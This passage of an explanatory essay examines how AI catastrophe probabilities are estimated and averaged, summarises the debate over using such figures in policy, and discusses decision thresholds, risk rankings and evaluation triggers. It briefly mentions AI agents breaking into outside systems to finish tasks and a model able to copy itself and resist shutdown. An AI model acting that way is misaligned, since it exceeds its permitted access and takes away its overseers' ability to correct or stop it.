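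Some of the change in method was a response to evidence. Company leaders and more than 1,300 employees had called for a slower pace, so their supposed calm was no longer reassuring. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress was also a reason to trust them less. But readers can't tell this from the two headline figures. Anyone who changes method should recalculate the old estimate with the new method and publish both. Here, that would have shown a rise from 15.5% to 17.4%.

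### How to average two estimates

The superforecasters' figure in the calculation was 0.88%. An ordinary weighted average gives:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

The writer could instead have averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. With the same weights and inputs, this gives 4.9%.

The ordinary average hardly responds to how low the lower figure is. If superforecasters had said one in a billion, the average would still have been 16.9%. Averaging log-odds has the opposite fault, because one absurdly confident person can dominate the result. The same one-in-a-billion forecast would have pulled it down to about 1 in 280,000.

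Whether to average the probabilities or their log-odds depends on what the weights mean. If they mean a 60% chance that the superforecasters' figure is the right one to use and a 40% chance that the model's is, the ordinary average is correct. If both figures are imperfect readings of the same evidence, averaging log-odds is usually more sensible. A participant in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* saw good reasons to average log-odds by default there, but also a reasonable argument for simple averages. The 17.42% post leaves open whether superforecasters are well calibrated or biased, which is closer to the first interpretation. On that interpretation, though, nearly all of the 17.4% comes from a 40% chance that the post's own model is right, and the post calls the weight largely arbitrary.

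The two inputs also measure different things. The 0.88% is the median superforecaster's chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The eleven claims have no common deadline, and "doom" could mean extinction or some other permanent disaster. Using the superforecasters' figure for 2100, which was 2.4%, changes the result, as does the 80% weight that the writer says superforecasters had the year before:

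| Superforecasters' figure and weight | Ordinary average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (by 2050), weight 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 2.4% (by 2100), weight 60% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.88% (by 2050), weight 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

Correcting the definition could raise or lower the answer. Superforecasters would give a lower figure for extinction than for the death of 10% of humanity, but their figure leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills few people. Reasonable choices about dates, weights and averaging can produce anything from about 2% to 18%, so the decimals in 17.42% are meaningless.

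### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue elsewhere that AI is a normal technology, think governments should ignore such numbers. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- Past cases can supply a rate, as they do for car accidents. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases.
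- A well-tested theory can supply one. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has such a theory for AI.
- A forecaster can offer a personal judgement. Without past cases or a theory behind it, they call this "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary forecasts can't reveal who is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. That forecaster could be overstating one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

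They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an unexplained guess isn't one. Officials may also misinterpret the guess. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that assigning probabilities to such events can be useful for policy. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the question. According to a summary of her post, probabilities also make forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress and can complement scenario planning. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. That seems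 unfair, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to basing policy on these estimates.

A reader who commented on the essay found a more serious weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer, that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

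Another reader pointed out that a government can't work out from a probability of doom what any policy would achieve. If we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. An official needs to know the risk with and without a policy, and most published estimates give neither.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that a single number shouldn't justify a costly law. Their claim that little evidence could change anyone's estimate has weakened since 2024, at least for the earlier steps toward catastrophe. In 2024, people could mostly only speculate about whether agents would break into outside systems to finish a task, but in 2026 they could read logs of it happening. Estimates for the last steps, from such incidents to the death or disempowerment of much of humanity, still depend almost entirely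 on judgement.

### Ranges, rankings and triggers

An assessor who accepts much of this criticism still has to advise decision-makers. She can start by working out which probabilities would change the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%, because 1% of a tenth of $1 trillion is $1 billion. If her range is 2% to 20%, she can recommend the measure without narrowing the range. If her range is 0.1% to 10%, the decision depends on where in that range the probability lies, and she should say so. A measure with the same effect that costs $50 million is worthwhile above 0.05%, so she could recommend it even at the bottom of the wider range.

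A range is useful only if its author explains what it covers. A range of 0.1% to 10% might be the spread of several experts' estimates or the results of one model under different assumptions, and in either case it leaves out the chance that everyone has overlooked something.

Sometimes a ranking is enough. An assessor may be confident that a large cyber attack is more likely than an engineered pandemic, or that the risk from agents is higher than she thought a year ago, without having a reliable probability for any of them. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for placing risks in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind each placement. A government can use a ranking to decide what to examine first, but not how much to spend, because even the top-ranked risk might be tiny.

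A government or company can also tie a decision to an observable trigger. For example, a rule could require a developer to stop using a model if an outside evaluator finds that it can copy itself and resist shutdown, and to wait until specified protections are in place before using it again. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% might both accept this rule, because the first expects it never to apply and the second expects to need it.

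Whoever sets a trigger for action implicitly judges how likely the danger is. Acting at the first sign of a dangerous ability makes sense only if the danger is fairly likely or false alarms do little harm. Tests can also miss an ability, and companies may rewrite the rule as they get close to meeting the trigger. A useful rule therefore specifies who runs the test, who can change the rule, and what the developer must do if the result is unclear.
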